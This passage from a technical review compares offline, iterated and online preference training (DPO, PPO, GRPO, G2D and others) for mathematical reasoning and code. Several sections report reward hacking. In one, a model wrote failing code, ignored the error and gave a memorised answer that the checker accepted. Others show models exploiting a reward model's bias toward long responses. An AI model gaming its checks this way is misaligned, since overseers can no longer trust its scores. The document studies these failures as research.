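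Xu and colleagues tested this by training small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO also overrated some responses outside the data, but the KL penalty limited the effect.

### Results on programming competitions

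Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on programming problems, where test cases serve as the answer checker. The results below are all for Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers used the public test cases to select ten for the hidden tests. The scores for APPS, another collection of programming problems, are pass@5.

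| | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0.0% | – | – |
| Iterated DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The DPO pairs were correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, so they were off-policy from the first update. Staleness in the narrow sense therefore did not cause DPO's score of zero. After one pass through the pairs, the model produced a lot of meaningless code.

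Iterated DPO, which used the model's own programs, did better but remained below SFT on all three tests. On APPS, however, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and, if none was correct, took a correct one from the dataset. For the hardest problems, the chosen program was therefore one that the model might never have written.

PPO's advantage depended heavily on its settings. With a small batch and no other improvements, it scored only 18.0% on introductory APPS problems, far below both SFT and iterated DPO. Normalising the scores, enlarging the batch and gradually updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%. Model size also mattered, as PPO with 7 billion parameters scored 29.4%, slightly below SFT's 30.0%. These results show that well-tuned PPO can work where DPO fails, but they do not isolate the effect of fresh samples.

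### A theorem about coverage

Song and colleagues turned the problem of missing responses into a general theorem. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model and measure coverage by the ratio π(y)/πref(y), which is how many times as likely a response has become. A high ratio means that the trained model often gives a response that was rare in the data. Their two coverage conditions are:

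- **Global coverage:** the ratio stays below some number C for every response and every policy that the model could become.
- **Partial coverage:** the ratio stays below some number C′ for every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

The theorem concerns how far a method falls short of the best possible value of the objective, average reward minus the KL penalty. Let ε be the average squared error in the reward, measured on responses from the reference model. For DPO this is the error in the implicit reward, and for reinforcement learning it is the error in the reward model. Song and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

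shortfall of DPO ≤ C × √ε

shortfall of reinforcement learning ≤ C′ × √ε

The second result requires a reward model whose output stays between −R and R, and a training method that fully optimises the objective. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, because some policies have an accurate implicit reward on the data but an objective value of minus infinity.

The proof starts from the fact that both methods estimate the reward accurately only on the reference model's responses. The trained model gives different responses, where the error can be larger by a factor of up to the coverage ratio. Reinforcement learning limits this ratio because it computes the KL penalty on the model's own samples. Moving away from the reference model can raise the reward by at most 2R, so a KL divergence above 2R/β would add a penalty larger than any possible gain in reward. DPO measures changes in probability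 only on the responses in its dataset, so nothing keeps the trained model's KL divergence below this limit.

The counterexample again has three responses, and the reference model produces only two of them. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by just 0.01 for both, and β is 0.1, each has only exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have. The missing 10% can go to the third response, which the reference model never produces, so the KL divergence becomes infinite. With an error of 0.05, 39% could go there. Unlike Xu and colleagues' example, this one works with finite rewards and a nearly perfect fit to the data.

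Global coverage is impossible in practice for a language model. The 300-token solution described at the start had a probability of about two in a hundred trillion, so a policy that always gave it would have a ratio of about 50 trillion, and C must be at least that large. The theorem therefore shows that DPO lacks a useful guarantee, but it does not show that DPO will do badly. C′ can also be enormous, because a modest KL divergence still allows exponentially large ratios. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C′ is reasonably small.

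An answer checker changes the comparison because it can correctly grade any new solution. Online training then has no reward error, so the bound on its shortfall is zero whatever the coverage. Optimising the objective is still hard if the model never samples a correct solution. The theorem fits DPO less well, because with such labels DPO's implicit reward never converges to the true reward.

DPO can also generalise beyond its data. In an example from Song and colleagues, DPO training of a simple linear model makes the best response more likely, even though that response appears in no pair. Both responses in the pair become less likely, so the displacement is beneficial here.

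### Unlabelled samples and repeated sampling

If the problem comes from uncontrolled KL divergence, new samples could help even without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and uses new responses sampled from the current model only to compute a KL penalty. On a summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model won 50.5% of comparisons after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO.

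The benefit did not extend to mathematics. When Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.6% with DPO and to 73.8% with HyPO. But the training data were not mathematical, so this is a weak test of the method for reasoning.

Sampling and labelling new pairs offers a larger theoretical gain. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied DPO in rounds, with new pairs from the latest model each time. If each round has enough pairs, it brings the model closer to the optimal policy, and the next set of pairs covers that policy better. The number of pairs needed to reach an error of ε grows with log(1/ε) for this method, but with 1/ε² in the worst case for any method that uses only pairs from the starting model. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore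 doubles the number of pairs for the online method but multiplies it by 100 for the offline one.

This proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a simple policy in which a linear function of fixed features determines the probabilities. Kim and colleagues also designed a sampling scheme that needs only two rounds, so even in their theory a few well-chosen datasets can replace continuous sampling.

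### Testing coverage and quality directly

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared fixed and fresh samples under the same loss, IPO. They trained models with 770 million parameters on one summarisation dataset and three chat datasets. They used a much larger model as the true judge, both to label the fixed pairs and to score the finished models. Labels for the online version came from a smaller preference model trained on the same fixed pairs, so online training used no additional judgements from the true judge.

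Online training still reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and it generally won more often at a given KL divergence from the starting model. The difference was clearest on summarisation and on a dataset of helpful replies. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so tuning does not explain the result.

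To test whether better coverage would close the gap, they then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. The pairs would have reproduced the online run almost exactly in their original order, but in random order they gave little improvement over the original fixed dataset. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The pairs helped most when the model trained on each one at roughly the time it was likely to give such responses.

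Response quality did not explain the gap between fixed datasets and online sampling. Tang and colleagues made a new fixed dataset from the final online model, whose responses were far better than the originals, but the model trained on these pairs improved only slightly. Datasets worked better if at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, which made the data closer to on-policy for the first updates.

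Tang and colleagues also tested how accurately each trained model's implicit reward identified the better response in the fixed pairs. The offline models chose correctly about 60% to 70% of the time, whereas the online models did no better than chance. But the online models wrote better responses. Offline training had taught the models to rank a particular set of responses, which is a different skill from producing good ones. Offline training also reduced the probability of the preferred responses more than online training did.

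The findings on coverage had exceptions. Shuffled online pairs nearly matched online training on one chat dataset, and matched it when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the preferred response. With larger models (up to 11 billion parameters), the shuffled pairs closed more of the gap on two of the three datasets tested, so coverage may explain more of the difference for large models than the main experiments suggest.

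These results do not contradict the theorem of Song and colleagues, even though better coverage barely helped. The saved pairs covered only the responses that one online run had produced, which is far less than global coverage. The theorem also concerns policies that fit the data accurately, however the optimiser finds them, so it does not consider the order of the data. Tang and colleagues show that this order matters a great deal when a real model learns from a limited number of updates.

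Tang and colleagues' results may understate the value of new samples for reasoning. Their online version relied on a preference model that became less accurate as the responses changed, a problem that an answer checker avoids. They note that online training has a clear advantage when the true reward is available, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO also performed worse than online DPO in mathematics.

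### When fresh samples matter most

Tajwar and colleagues found that the benefit of fresh samples depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the best responses. In one task, shorter responses earned a higher reward, so the best responses were very unlikely under the reference model. In another, the best response had the average length in the dataset, which the reference model often produced.

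One study trained a model with PPO, sampling between 64 and 256 responses at a time and using 64 for each update. With 256 responses, the last of the four updates used responses from the model as it was three updates earlier. This small lag slowed learning when the best responses were short, but made little difference when they were of average length. The harm was greatest when the best responses were short and the preference data also differed greatly from the reference model's output.

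Reusing responses for several updates did less harm. PPO learned about as well with eight updates per response as with one, probably because of its clipping. Imitating the best of several samples worked better with two updates than with one, but many more updates made it worse.

Tajwar and colleagues also compared online and offline DPO. When the best responses were unlikely at the start, online DPO learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO, and it also beat PPO. When the best responses were already likely, all the methods performed similarly.

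For mathematics, this suggests that new samples should matter more on a problem with a 2% pass rate than on one with a 90% pass rate. However, a model can shorten its responses gradually and earn a little more reward each time, while an answer checker gives no reward for a nearly correct solution, so progress on a hard problem may be much less smooth.

Experiments with data from other models give mixed results. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on either its own responses or those of a smaller model, Aya. The model improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses, but Aya's responses produced gains of at most 1.7 points, often close to zero. The paper attributes the difference to who generated the responses, not to their quality. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that off-policy pairs can work better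 at some stages of chat training.

### G2D: a short online warm-up before offline DPO

Verma and Ravindran argue that fixed pairs can work well if they come from the right model and the right problems. Their method, G2D (short for "GRPO to DPO"), uses online training only to prepare the dataset:

1. Train the starting model with GRPO for K updates.
2. Freeze this model, sample eight solutions to each of 1,500 MATH problems, and make one pair for each problem with both correct and incorrect solutions.
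3. Discard the warmed-up model and train a new copy of the starting model on these pairs with standard DPO.

Returning to the starting model in the last step shows how much the pairs themselves contribute. If DPO had continued from the warmed-up model, any improvement could have come from the GRPO stage. Verma and Ravindran report these results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over five random seeds:

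| | MATH-500 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1% | – |
| Offline DPO, no warm-up | 56.2% | 2.2 |
| G2D, K = 150 | 62.4% | 3.8 |
| G2D, K = 300 | 59.2% | 7.0 |
| G2D, K = 500 | 58.5% | 10.4 |
| G2D, K = 700 | 56.4% | 14.5 |
| G2D, K = 1,000 | 57.6% | 20.8 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 51.6% | 26.6 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 53.2% | 52.2 |

With 150 updates of warm-up, G2D scored 6.2 points more than plain offline DPO and 10.8 points more than GRPO with groups of two. It took about a seventh of GRPO's computing time. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 90% and 92% throughout, so the improvement on MATH did not reduce accuracy on easier problems.

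This result doesn't fit well with the view that staleness is the main problem. Pairs generated without a warm-up come from the starting model, so they are exactly on-policy at the first update. Yet the starting model learned more from pairs generated with a warm-up, which come from a different model and are off-policy throughout. The best pairs came from a model that had changed only a little, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that data should stay close to the starting model.

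The size of the dataset does not explain the gain. Every value of K gave about 700 pairs, and the best one gave slightly fewer (691) than no warm-up (708). Verma and Ravindran therefore looked at how evenly each problem's eight solutions divided into correct and incorrect ones, using two measures of how informative the problems were. The middle-band fraction is the share of usable problems on which three, four or five of the eight solutions were correct. The other measure is the average entropy,

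H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the observed pass rate. H is 1 if four of the eight solutions are correct, and about 0.54 if only one is. Verma and Ravindran propose that a short warm-up gives the model more problems on which it is uncertain. With a longer warm-up, it always solves many of these, and they drop out of the dataset.

Both measures were highest at K = 150, but the differences were tiny. The middle-band fraction rose from 33.9% without a warm-up to 36.3%, or about 11 more problems, and average entropy rose from 0.761 to 0.770. Across the six values of K, Verma and Ravindran report correlations with accuracy of 0.25 for entropy and 0.37 for the middle-band fraction. With only six settings, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

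Even these weak correlations depend on a single setting, K = 150. Without it, the averages in the table give a negative correlation for both measures. For example, K = 700 had the second-highest middle-band fraction but almost the lowest accuracy. The warm-up may have improved the pairs in some other way, such as by making the correct solutions clearer.

The comparison with GRPO is also weak, as Verma and Ravindran acknowledge. To save time, they cut off GRPO's solutions after 384 tokens, compared with 512 for the DPO pairs, so sound solutions that needed more space counted as wrong. GRPO also used groups of only two or four solutions, while sixteen is more usual. Even at the ideal pass rate of 50%, the solutions in about half of all groups of two are both correct or both incorrect, and these groups provide no training signal. The version of GRPO with groups of two, which G2D beat, improved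 the starting model by only 2.5 points.

Results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were less impressive. It scored 47.1% with plain offline DPO, 49.4% with the best warm-up, which took 500 updates, and only 46.4% with a warm-up of 150 updates. GRPO scored 46.1% with groups of two and 47.5% with groups of four. Before the warm-up, the answer checker could not read the final answer in about 30% of Llama's solutions, so some correct solutions were labelled as rejected. A longer warm-up taught the model to present its answers properly, so part of the benefit for Llama came from more accurate labels.

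Two simpler changes, neither of which requires online training, greatly increased the number of usable problems. When Verma and Ravindran replaced the hardest MATH problems (level 5) with level 2 problems, the share of problems that gave a pair rose from 26% to 47%. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the share from 23% to 47%.

### Reusing another model's solutions

In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) saved the solutions that a teacher model produced during its GRPO training and used them to train other models, the students. Plain DPO on the teacher's correct and incorrect solutions improved strong students but made weak ones collapse. The pairs may contain mistakes that a student would never make and correct solutions that it would be very unlikely to write.

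Tiwari and colleagues made the method more reliable by choosing the data according to the teacher's pass rate. They first used SFT on problems that the teacher always solved, to make the student more likely to write like the teacher. They then used DPO on problems that the teacher solved only some of the time, from the easiest to the hardest. For each problem, they paired the correct and the incorrect solution to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, because students tended to assign high probability to the same solutions.

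On average, this matched the usual way of teaching a student, which is to train it on correct solutions newly generated by the finished teacher. It also avoided generating about 58 million tokens for mathematics and 18 million for programming. This saving applies only if the teacher has already been trained online, and the comparison does not cover training the student online.

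## Replacing the pairs during training

A researcher can keep preference pairs up to date by periodically pausing training to sample new solutions from the current model and build new pairs from them. Generating the solutions delays training, so it matters how often the pairs need replacing.

### From one dataset to new pairs at every update

Lanchantin and colleagues describe all the versions of DPO with one number, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model (the copy that writes the solutions):

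| Version of DPO | Updates between refreshes |
|---|---|
| Offline | Infinite, because the generating model never changes |
| Iterated | One pass through the dataset, often hundreds or thousands of updates |
| Semi-online | Usually fewer, such as 5, 10 or 100 |
| Online | 1 |

The training loop is the same for all of them:

1. Copy the current model into the generating model and, optionally, into the reference model as well.
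2. Take enough problems for the next s updates, sample solutions from the generating model, and make pairs with the answer checker.
3. Make s updates with the DPO loss.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improves.

If s is 100, the solutions come from a model that is between 0 and 99 versions old, or about 50 on average. A larger s makes solutions easier to generate, because the machines can work on more batches in parallel (100 in this case), but it does not reduce the number of solutions needed if each problem comes up only once.

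Studies differ in whether they use new problems in each round. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) used about 160,000 new problems per round from a large collection. With a smaller collection, it used the same problems in every round until accuracy stopped improving. Xiong and colleagues divided 60,000 problems among three rounds, while Pang and colleagues used the same problems in all four of theirs. When a round uses new problems, some of the gain may come from those problems rather than from the newly sampled solutions.

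### Refreshing the reference model

With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty always measures distance from the starting model. If the reference is updated each round, the penalty limits only how far the model moves within that round.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(1/β). A second round that uses this policy as its reference multiplies them by exp(1/β) again. After T rounds the total factor is exp(T/β), the same as for one round with β divided by T. If β is 1, a pass rate of 1% rises to 2.7% after one round, 7% after two and 17% after three. With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimum, and new pairs only help the model get closer to it.

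Replacing the reference with the current model also resets every pair's margin to 0 and its gradient weight to 0.5, even if that weight had fallen close to 0.

Xiong and colleagues tested both choices on Gemma-1.1-it-7B, with three rounds of DPO:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Three rounds, fixed reference | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Refreshed reference, round 1 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
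| Refreshed reference, round 2 | 82.5% | 49.7% |
| Refreshed reference, round 3 | 83.9% | 51.2% |

The two procedures first differ in the second round, so the later rounds with a fixed reference apparently brought no benefit. Xiong and colleagues suggest that keeping the model close to the reference is less useful in mathematics than in chat because the reward is more accurate in mathematics.

Even with a refreshed reference, limiting how far the model moved from it within each round still helped. A beta of 0.1 gave better final results than 0.01 or 0.5. The lowest value produced the largest gain in the first round but smaller ones afterwards. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's solutions, which are used as training data for the next round.

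### How much accuracy fixed pairs cost

Lanchantin and colleagues compared the regimes under nearly the same conditions. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the 261,440 problems that remained after filtering NuminaMath, a large collection of competition mathematics. Every run used the same answer checker to label solutions, the same learning rate, a batch size of 64 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. One pass through the problems takes about 4,000 updates, so an interval of 100 updates means roughly 40 refreshes per pass.

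The table gives accuracy with standard errors in parentheses. The NuminaMath column is for 1,980 held-out problems.

| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) | 23.7% (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) | 28.8% (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) | 35.1% (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) | 31.4% (4.3) |
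| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) | 32.9% (5.2) |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) | 33.6% (5.1) |

Most of the gap between offline DPO and online GRPO came from the fixed data, and very little came from the choice of loss. GRPO scored 4.4 points higher on MATH-500. Moving DPO from fixed pairs to online training added 5.0 points, and then changing the loss to GRPO took away 0.6. On the NuminaMath problems, the corresponding changes were +3.2 and −0.8. Offline DPO still achieved more than half of online DPO's improvement over the starting model on MATH-500.

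Replacing the pairs more often than every 100 updates did not clearly help. The run that replaced them every 10 updates did slightly worse on MATH-500 but not on NuminaMath, so there is no consistent trend.

On NuminaMath, the difference between offline and online DPO is about four times its combined standard error, while the difference between online DPO and GRPO is about one standard error. AMC23 is too small to separate any of the trained models. These standard errors come from sampling each finished model 50 times, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

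Lanchantin and colleagues also refreshed the reference model in the semi-online and online runs but kept it fixed in the offline run, so the DPO runs differed in more than the interval. Given what Xiong and colleagues found, the refreshed reference may account for part of the five points.

Experiments on chat suggest that new responses help even when the reference model is not updated. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in every run and used a reward model to choose the best and worst responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality judged here by GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.4% with offline DPO and to 62.8% with online DPO. But these results may not apply when an answer checker, rather than a reward model, is used to choose the pairs.

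### Why online DPO and GRPO gave similar results

The refreshed reference also brings the two losses closer together. If both the reference and the generating model are refreshed at every update, the current model and the reference are identical whenever the program calculates the gradient. The margin is then always 0, and the gradient weight is always 0.5. DPO steps in the direction

(β/2) × (gradient of log π(correct) − gradient of log π(incorrect))

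Beta now only scales the step and no longer holds the model near any earlier version.

If a share p of the N solutions in a group is correct, GRPO's scores are 1 − p for the correct ones and −p for the rest. Weighting the gradients by these scores and adding them up gives

N × p × (1 − p) × (average gradient of correct solutions − average gradient of incorrect solutions)

A randomly chosen DPO pair gives a noisier estimate of the same difference. Apart from GRPO's small KL penalty, the methods differ mainly in how they weight problems. DPO weights every usable problem equally, while GRPO gives a problem with a 50% pass rate almost three times the weight of one with a 10% pass rate. Since the methods are otherwise so similar, it is unsurprising that their online versions performed alike.

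The run with an interval of 100 did just as well, although it is a harder test of the DPO loss because the reference is up to 99 updates old and the margins are no longer zero.

The number of solutions in a GRPO group mattered more than the choice between the two online losses. GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with groups of four, 58.1% with groups of eight and 57.6% with groups of twelve. With groups of four, GRPO would have appeared three points worse than online DPO.

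### Shorter solutions and falling entropy

When Lanchantin and colleagues trained models online on maths with a fixed reference model, the solutions sometimes became extremely short and accuracy fell. Faster training made this more likely.

They trace the collapse to the lengths of the model's early solutions, which tended to be very short or very long. The shorter ones were more often correct, so training favoured short solutions and could make them too short. This could happen even if the answer checker made no mistakes. When the reference was refreshed, the solutions gradually became longer instead. This is surprising, because a fixed reference should keep the model closer to its starting point.

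Another warning sign was a fall in entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, but only 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. It fell substantially in the semi-online and online maths runs, with both DPO and GRPO, even when the average length was stable. As entropy falls, repeated samples become more alike, and the model is less likely to produce both correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

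Offline DPO showed no such fall in entropy, but this does not prove that it avoided the problem, because Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the solutions used for training, which in the offline run came from the starting model. They also tried rewarding higher entropy at several strengths in semi-online runs, but could not reliably keep entropy stable.

The experiments used only one starting model because computing resources were limited. Its solutions were also short by current standards, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, about a fifteenth of the average length of PCL-Reasoner-V1.5's AIME solutions after training. The results therefore do not show whether an interval of 100 is short enough for such long reasoning.

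### Rounds of DPO on other models

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 problems and an answer checker to form the pairs. The model reached an average accuracy of 48.2%, compared with 48.8% and 47.7% for two models trained with online reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Replacing the pairs a few times was therefore enough to match online training, which agrees with the results on Llama.

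This comparison is less controlled, however, because Tu and colleagues took some of the competing scores from other groups' reports, and differences in data or evaluation could easily change a score by a point. The starting model also mattered, as a single round of DPO did little for Llama-3.1-8B. Lanchantin and colleagues gained 6.3 points on MATH-500 from a single offline dataset, but they started with the instruction-tuned version of that model and used far more maths problems.

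Sampling every solution from the latest model is not always best. In each round, Xiong and colleagues normally sampled 20 solutions per problem from the latest model and 10 from the previous round's model. After three rounds, this mixture gave an accuracy of 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH, compared with 83.1% and 49.5% when all 30 solutions came from the latest model. The GSM8K difference could be due to chance, which is less likely for MATH because it has 5,000 test problems, although each figure comes from one training run.

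Xiong and colleagues attribute the result to variety in the solutions. The share of correct solutions rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, and the solutions became more alike. With only fresh solutions, MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round. The older model's solutions included mistakes and methods that the newer model had become less likely to produce. G2D's best pairs likewise came from a model slightly different from the one being trained.

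The number of samples per problem had a similar effect. In the first round, six samples per problem produced both correct and incorrect solutions for 60% of the problems, twelve did so for 83% and thirty for 92.5%. Going from six samples to twelve raised final MATH accuracy from 49.2% to 51.2%, but thirty gave no further gain. On a fixed budget, it may therefore be better to sample more solutions at each refresh than to refresh more often.

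Iteration does not rescue every setup. On programming competitions, Xu and colleagues found that iterated DPO still did worse than SFT.

*SVSR* (2026) extends the approach beyond text by applying semi-online DPO, after SFT, to a model that reasons about images and checks its own work.

### Training on older solutions at large scale

Online methods often train on solutions from earlier versions of the model, especially at large scale. GRPO can correct for the difference between versions, but Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues warn in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) that these corrections can become unstable when the earlier version lags far behind the current one.

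A method called OAPL leaves out the corrections and resembles semi-online DPO. It starts from DPO's formula for the reward, with the generating model πold as the reference. Instead of cancelling the unknown Z by comparing two solutions, OAPL estimates it from a group of sampled solutions and gives each solution its own target:

A(y) = r(y) − β × log(average of exp(r/β) over the group)

loss = (β × log[π(y)/πold(y)] − A(y))²

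Suppose half the solutions in a group are correct and β is 1. The target is 0.38 for a correct solution and −0.62 for an incorrect one. OAPL's loss is lowest when each correct solution is 1.46 times as likely as before and each incorrect one is 0.54 times as likely. With pairs from an answer checker, DPO sets no such limit on how far apart the two likelihoods move. OAPL's loss also rises if a correct solution becomes less likely, so it directly discourages likelihood displacement.

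Sakhi and colleagues show that the probabilities of all responses must still add up to 1, which can move the optimum away from these targets. If ρ is the factor by which a solution's probability changes, the optimum satisfies

log ρ + τ × ρ = A/β

where τ is a number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If τ is 0, a solution with A/β = 5 becomes 148 times as likely. If τ is 1, it becomes only 3.7 times as likely. A positive τ therefore stops the model from concentrating on a few old solutions that happened to score well.

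Whether τ is positive depends on how the rewards are centred. Sakhi and colleagues propose subtracting the group average and adding β, which guarantees a positive τ. In their experiments, training was more stable with this method than with OAPL when the solutions were older. A method can tolerate some staleness if its loss limits the influence of each solution.

### When another model labels the responses

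New responses need new labels, and a learned reward model may grade them less reliably than an answer checker would. The multilingual study *CroCo* found no benefit from online DPO with an outside reward model. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points after 200 updates and kept that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. The paper attributes this to the model learning to exploit the reward model's biases. In offline training, the reward model scores a fixed set of responses once, but in online training it keeps scoring responses that the model has learned to write, so any scoring error can grow.

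The experiment did not test this explanation separately. The online pairs also came from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 responses is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1.8 for the best of 16. The online pairs therefore probably had a smaller difference in quality. The paper calls the result suggestive because it covers only one language and one online method.

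Online training can still work well with an outside reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues used one for the online DPO that produced their large gain on AlpacaEval. They found signs of exploitation, since the reward model gave higher scores to long responses, which became longer during training. To allow for this, they chose the final version of each model by its length-adjusted reward. Online training on chat improved the chat scores but reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

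*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) gives another reason iterated DPO can do better in chat. Iterated DPO usually trains a separate preference model on the original pairs and uses it to label new responses. These labels add no information from human judges, yet iteration still improves the result.

One controlled experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on chat data labelled by a larger reward model, whose judgements were treated as ground truth. Offline DPO won 63.3% of comparisons on average. Iterated DPO won 41.2% after one round, 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three. Each round used a third of the prompts, so iterated DPO had used all of them by the time it overtook offline DPO.

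Zhang and colleagues found that the separate preference model was better than DPO's implicit reward at estimating preferences and at picking the best and worst of several new responses. They suggest that the implicit reward is too flexible, because it could memorise randomly flipped labels and the separate model could not.

They then tried to get the same benefit without new responses. Their method, DP3O, trains the preference model on the fixed pairs and uses its predictions to soften the labels. If p is the predicted probability that the chosen response is better, and α sets how much the original label counts, the loss is

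target = α + (1 − α) × p

loss = −target × log σ(margin) − (1 − target) × log σ(−margin)

If α is 0 and p is 0.8, the best margin is 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO sets no limit.

DP3O won 68.0% of comparisons, which closed about half the gap between offline and iterated DPO. The preference model therefore seems to explain about half of iteration's advantage in this experiment. DP3O took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterated DPO and 0.92 for ordinary DPO.

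This benefit largely disappears with an answer checker. A correct solution always ranks above an incorrect one, so p is 1 and the DP3O loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that softer labels based on the true preference probabilities make the loss less noisy, unless those probabilities are all 0 or 1. Softer labels also cannot explain the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found in mathematics, because the same checker labelled the offline and online solutions.

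When Zhang and colleagues trained larger models on general chat data, DP3O reduced the loss of mathematical accuracy but did not prevent it. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 46.3% after SFT and fell to 38.7% with DPO and 43.3% with DP3O.

### Errors in the answer checker

An answer checker can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO makes the model more likely to produce anything the checker accepts, including wrong solutions. DPO does the same when the checker is used to choose the pairs.

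The risk of accepting false solutions is greatest on hard problems. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts pass the checker without solving the problem. If another 40% do solve it, about one in 41 accepted solutions is false, but if only 0.1% solve it, ten out of eleven are false.

Offline training limits how often the model can be rewarded for such a trick. With eight samples per problem, a trick the model uses in 1% of its attempts appears on about 8% of problems. The dataset stays the same even if training makes the trick more common, whereas online training would sample it more often. At 10% of attempts, the trick would appear on about 57% of problems, and each new pair could reinforce it further. Semi-online training has the same feedback loop, but delays it until the next refresh.

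Zhang and colleagues showed how badly repeated labelling can go wrong by flipping some of the original labels at random. The preference model learned from these labels and then graded every new response. The table gives average win rates:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterated, round 1 | Iterated, round 2 | Iterated, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
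| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

Iteration still helped when 30% of the labels were wrong, but at 45% each round made the model worse. In every round, the preference model picked the best and worst of eight responses, and this tends to select the responses it scores least accurately. A working answer checker makes far fewer errors, but its errors are more likely to be systematic, and a model can learn to exploit systematic errors.

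Refreshing the pairs also gives researchers a chance to remove new kinds of false solution. Xiong and colleagues noticed that their model had memorised some of the known answers. It would write code that failed, ignore the error message and give the right answer anyway. The answer checker accepted these solutions, so the researchers filtered them out before making the pairs. Tu and colleagues used extra negative examples to stop their model from exploiting a learned reward model. In fully online training, a filter for false solutions has to run automatically at every update, and it can catch only the tricks its designers anticipated.

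## What a correct-or-incorrect label leaves out

Even a flawless answer checker shows only whether a solution's final answer is right. The label does not show where an incorrect solution went wrong or how sound the reasoning is in a correct one. GRPO has the same two gaps as DPO because it uses the same labels. DPO also discards how often the model solves the problem when it reduces a group of samples to one pair, whereas GRPO keeps this information.

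### How hard the problem is for the model

Suppose a model samples eight solutions to each of two problems. GRPO's scores depend on how many are correct:

| | Score of each correct solution | Score of each incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 correct | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 of 8 correct | +0.25 | −0.75 |

GRPO gives the largest weights to the two rare successes on the harder problem and to the two rare failures on the easier one. A DPO pair has one correct and one incorrect solution in both cases, so it looks the same whether the correct solution was typical or lucky.

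The loss is smaller than the table suggests. The earlier comparison of online DPO and GRPO showed that, on fresh samples, they differ mainly in how they weight problems. GRPO weights each problem in proportion to its number of possible pairs. Both problems in the table have 12 possible pairs, so they have the same total influence under GRPO. A problem with four correct solutions has 16 pairs, and a problem with one has 7. DPO could keep this weighting information by including every pair or by weighting a single pair by the number of possible pairs.

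*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar result for the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The objective is again a contrast between all correct and all incorrect solutions, but this standard deviation sets the problem's weight, which makes the weights more equal. A problem with one correct solution out of eight has 66% of the weight of a problem with four, compared with 44% without the division.

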